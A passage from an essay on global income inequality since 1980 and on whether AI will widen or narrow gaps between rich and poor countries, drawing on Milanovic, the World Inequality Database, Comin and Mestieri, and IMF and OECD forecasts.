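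The example also shows why people can disagree about whether the world has become more equal. The average difference between two people's incomes rises from 6 to 6.3, but the Gini falls. The Gini is a relative measure, so it falls if the poor gain more in percentage terms, even if the rich gain more money.

### Global inequality since 1980

Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, finds that global inequality hardly changed during the later part of the period Jaumotte and colleagues studied. He estimates a global Gini of 0.69 in both 1988 and 2003, and 0.60 in 2018. His 1980 figure is 0.67, but it uses each country's economic output per person instead of average incomes from household surveys, so the small increase up to 1988 may not be real.

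To find out why global inequality fell, Milanovic also calculated the Theil index, another measure of inequality. Unlike the Gini, it splits exactly into inequality between countries' average incomes and inequality within countries.

| Year | Global Gini | Theil points from gaps between countries | Theil points from gaps within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 0.69 | 81 | 19 |
| 2003 | 0.69 | 70 | 24 |
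| 2018 | 0.60 | 39 | 32 |

The part due to gaps between countries fell by half, mainly because incomes grew quickly in China and later in India and other Asian countries. The part due to gaps within countries grew, but by much less. Most of that growth, from 23 to 31 points, appears between 2011 and 2013. National inequality rarely changes that fast, so differences between the surveys probably explain some of the increase.

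Other researchers agree that the global Gini fell after 2000 but disagree about by how much. Milanovic puts the decline at about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and he cites estimates ranging from 4 to 10 points, some of which cover shorter periods. Household surveys miss some of the income of the very rich, but he calculates that correcting for this would add about 2 points to the Gini and hardly affect the trend.

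The World Inequality Database's *World Inequality Report 2026* gives a less favourable picture. It puts the richest tenth's share of world income at 52% in 1980, 58% in 2000 and 53% in 2025. The poorest half's share rose slowly, from 6% to 7% and then 8%. Measured by the richest tenth's share, global inequality rose for most of the years in the IMF study, while the share of the middle 40% fell. But inequality by this measure had been falling for about two decades when Weidinger and colleagues described it as increasing.

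According to the World Inequality Database, incomes since 1980 have grown by 1.8% a year for the poorest half and 1.2% for the richest tenth, but faster than either for the richest thousandth. On this basis, the database's researchers describe income inequality as still increasing.

Spending became more equal much faster than income. Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026), in *The present and future of global inequality*, estimate that the richest tenth spent about 40 times as much per person as the poorest half in 2000 and 18 times as much in 2025. The World Inequality Database measures income before tax, much of which the rich save or pay in taxes, so both estimates can be right. Spending is a better measure of living standards, while income better shows who is accumulating wealth. Absolute gaps have grown throughout, as *Revisiting the trends in global inequality* also finds.

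Researchers also disagree about whether inequality within countries is still rising. The World Inequality Database reported in 2021 that it had increased significantly over the previous two decades. But Alvaredo, Bourguignon and colleagues (2026) compared several sources, including that database, for 2000 to 2019 and found that inequality within countries was falling or stable more often than it was rising. Computers kept spreading during those years, so if technology was still pushing inequality up as strongly as in the IMF study, something else must have offset it in many countries.

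### Why the decline may be ending

The decline in global inequality depended heavily on China and India. Paul and Sumner, two development researchers, calculated a Gini coefficient for countries' average incomes, weighted by population. It fell from about 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and has been flat since. Without China and India, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024. Many poor countries therefore fell behind while the world as a whole became more equal.

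China can no longer reduce global inequality as much as it did, because many of its people are no longer poor by world standards. When one person's income rises and everyone else's stays the same, the Gini increases only if that person's position in the income ranking, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, is above this threshold:

threshold = (1 + Gini) ÷ 2

With a global Gini of 0.60, the threshold is 0.80, so the person has to be in roughly the richest fifth of the world. Milanovic estimates that a quarter of China's urban population was already above this level in 2018.

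The same threshold shows how AI could affect national and global inequality in opposite ways. A person with the median income of Western Europe, North America and Oceania is richer than about 90% of the world. If AI raised the pay of lower-paid American office workers who are still in the world's richest fifth, it could reduce inequality in the United States while increasing it worldwide.

Milanovic expects future global inequality to depend mainly on growth in India and the most populous African countries. Since 1950, only six African countries have had income per person grow by at least 5% a year for five years in a row, and Ethiopia is the only very populous one. Language models have historically performed badly in several of the main languages of these populous countries, including Amharic, Oromo, Yoruba and Hausa. If that poor performance slowed growth there, it would matter more for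 global inequality than the same problem in a small rich country.

### Technologies that arrive sooner but spread less

*If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) is a better source for the claim that technology widens gaps between countries. Comin and Mestieri traced the spread of 25 major technologies over two centuries. For each country, they measured the adoption lag, which is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival, and how intensively people used the technology once it had arrived.

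The delay before new technologies spread from rich countries to poor ones has shrunk, but the gap in how much the two groups use them has grown. Suppose one invention reaches a poor country 50 years after a rich one, and the poor country eventually uses a third as much of it per person. If a later invention arrives after only 10 years but the poor country uses just a sixth as much per person, the poor country falls further behind despite the shorter delay.

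Comin and Mestieri put these patterns into a model of economic growth to estimate their effect on incomes. In a 2013 version of the study, they concluded that the patterns account for 80% of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820. The published 2018 version is more cautious. According to its abstract, which Marginal Revolution quotes, the productivity implied by the model resembles the actual history of world incomes, and adoption lags account for a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century. As those lags have shrunk, differences in use have become more important.

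This research supports the general idea behind the 2021 argument, that a technology can be available everywhere and still benefit rich countries more, but it does not establish the reason Weidinger and colleagues give. People in a poor country might use a technology less because it suits them badly, as with seeds bred in another country to resist different pests, or because they lack money, electricity or training. The research covers two centuries, so it does not contradict the recent fall in global inequality, which came mostly from a few large countries catching up.

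AI appears to fit the pattern so far. A chatbot can reach most countries on the day it is released, but a much smaller share of people use AI in the Global South than in the North. Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, used Anthropic's data on Claude to measure how concentrated the value of AI use is in a few professional occupations within each country. Developing economies score close to 1 on their index, meaning virtually all the value comes from a small group of professionals. High-income economies average 0.4 to 0.5. These scores probably exaggerate the concentration, since people use Claude most often for programming.

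### Forecasts of larger gains in rich countries

In 2025, IMF economists estimated how AI might affect the gap between countries over the next ten years. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, start with how much AI might raise productivity in a benchmark country, then scale that figure for each region:

productivity gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness) ÷ (benchmark exposure × benchmark preparedness) × access

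Exposure is the share of workers whose occupations rely heavily on abilities that AI also has. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access covers the chips, data and other resources that AI requires, and it equals 1 for every region in most scenarios.

Because the formula multiplies these factors, a country's disadvantages compound. A country with half the benchmark's exposure and half its preparedness gets a quarter of the productivity gain. If it also has half the access, it gets an eighth.

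The researchers put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade and investment. After ten years, world output is 1.3% higher in the low scenario and nearly 4% higher in the high one. The United States gains most, with increases of 1.9% in the low scenario and 5.6% in the high one, and advanced economies gain up to about twice as much as low-income countries. If low-income countries and emerging economies other than China have only half the access, the US gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but does not close it, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs.

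The low and high scenarios differ because economists disagree about how much work AI can do. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to take over 4.6% of tasks profitably. Aghion and Bunel assume that AI could affect 60% of tasks in developed countries and that using it would be profitable for half of those, or 30% of all tasks. If AI is more capable than either estimate assumes, the formula gives larger productivity gains everywhere and a wider gap between countries.

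Even in the high scenario, the predicted gap is small compared with past differences in growth. If US output rises by 5.6% and a low-income country's by half as much, the ratio between them grows by 2.7% in ten years, or about 0.27% a year. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues report that the ratio between average consumption in the United States and India fell from 16 to 8 between 2000 and about 2025, or roughly 2.7% a year. The AI effect that the IMF model predicts would cancel only about a tenth of catch-up growth at that pace.

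The formula doesn't measure how well a language model works in a country's language, so the IMF's forecast of a wider gap doesn't depend on the 2021 argument. It would still hold if every language model handled Oromo as well as English. Poor accuracy in some languages could make the gap larger than forecast. The IMF's model also leaves out inequality within countries, the only kind Jaumotte and colleagues measured.

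### What exposure captures and what it misses

Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, estimated exposure for 141 countries. They left out China because it lacks the necessary data. They multiplied each occupation's exposure by its share of the country's workers and added up the results. Luxembourg had the highest score, 0.37, and Burundi the lowest, 0.14.

The share of white-collar workers alone accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. These managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up 61% of workers in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in farming.

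Exposure also predicts how much people use AI. In Microsoft's data, a country whose exposure score is 0.10 higher has an AI user share about 19 percentage points higher. Microsoft's researchers attributed a two-point gap in use to low-resource languages, but they did not adjust for the kinds of work people do. If countries with low-resource languages have fewer office workers than other countries with similar incomes, occupation may explain some of that gap.

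A high exposure score means that AI could save workers time, which might raise their pay or cost them their jobs. Murugan and colleagues stress that the score does not forecast either outcome. The scores also rest on the assumption that people in the same occupation do similar work everywhere. They start from Polish data on occupations, including 1,640 workers' judgments of how far AI could automate their tasks, but a shop manager in Poland may do very different work from one in Burundi.

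AI can also affect a country through its workers abroad. Money that migrants send home from Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's economy. Few Tajiks at home do the kind of work that AI affects most, but many families depend on wages earned in Russia, where more people do. When Murugan and colleagues include such payments, Tajikistan's exposure moves from below average to above average. Poorer families would share the gains if AI raised those migrants' wages, and the losses if it replaced the migrants.

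Other forecasts that rich countries will gain more from AI use similar reasoning. Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, combined the AI exposure of 16 industries with the readiness of 56 economies. They also found that advanced economies are likely to gain more, at least in the short run. They measured industries' exposure with US data, so they too assume that an industry uses AI in much the same way everywhere. The agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if their methods had differed.

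### Could AI help poorer countries catch up?

The main economic argument that poorer countries can catch up with richer ones is that copying a technology costs less than inventing it. Jaumotte and colleagues likewise write that developing countries could gain disproportionately from imitating existing technologies. The argument assumes that technologies that work in rich countries also work elsewhere. This may be truer of language models than of crop seeds, since Anthropic's models now score almost as well on exam questions in Yoruba as in English.

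A second argument, from Björkegren, is that AI can give poor people expertise they could never afford to hire. This could narrow the gap because rich countries already have plenty of agronomists and doctors. The argument assumes that people can afford to act on the advice. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says that AI could raise productivity in poorer countries. But it also says that weak infrastructure, skills and finance are likely to hold them back, as is a shortage of the knowledge-intensive services where most gains occur.

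Exposure scores capture little of this second kind of benefit. They measure how much of a worker's own job AI could do or speed up, so farming scores low. But AI that advises a farmer on when to plant can raise her harvest without doing any of her work.

A simple calculation shows how large such benefits would have to be. Cerutti and colleagues cite figures showing that up to 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to AI, compared with 26% in low-income countries. If AI raised output by 10% in each exposed job, and every job in a country produced the same amount, total output would rise by up to 6% in an advanced economy and 2.6% in a low-income country. To match the 6% gain, the low-income country would also need AI to raise output by about 4.6% in its other jobs, many of which are in farming.

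A good farm adviser could plausibly produce a gain of that size, but nobody has yet shown that one does so across a whole country. The FarmerChat trial in Oromia could easily fail to detect a gain that small.
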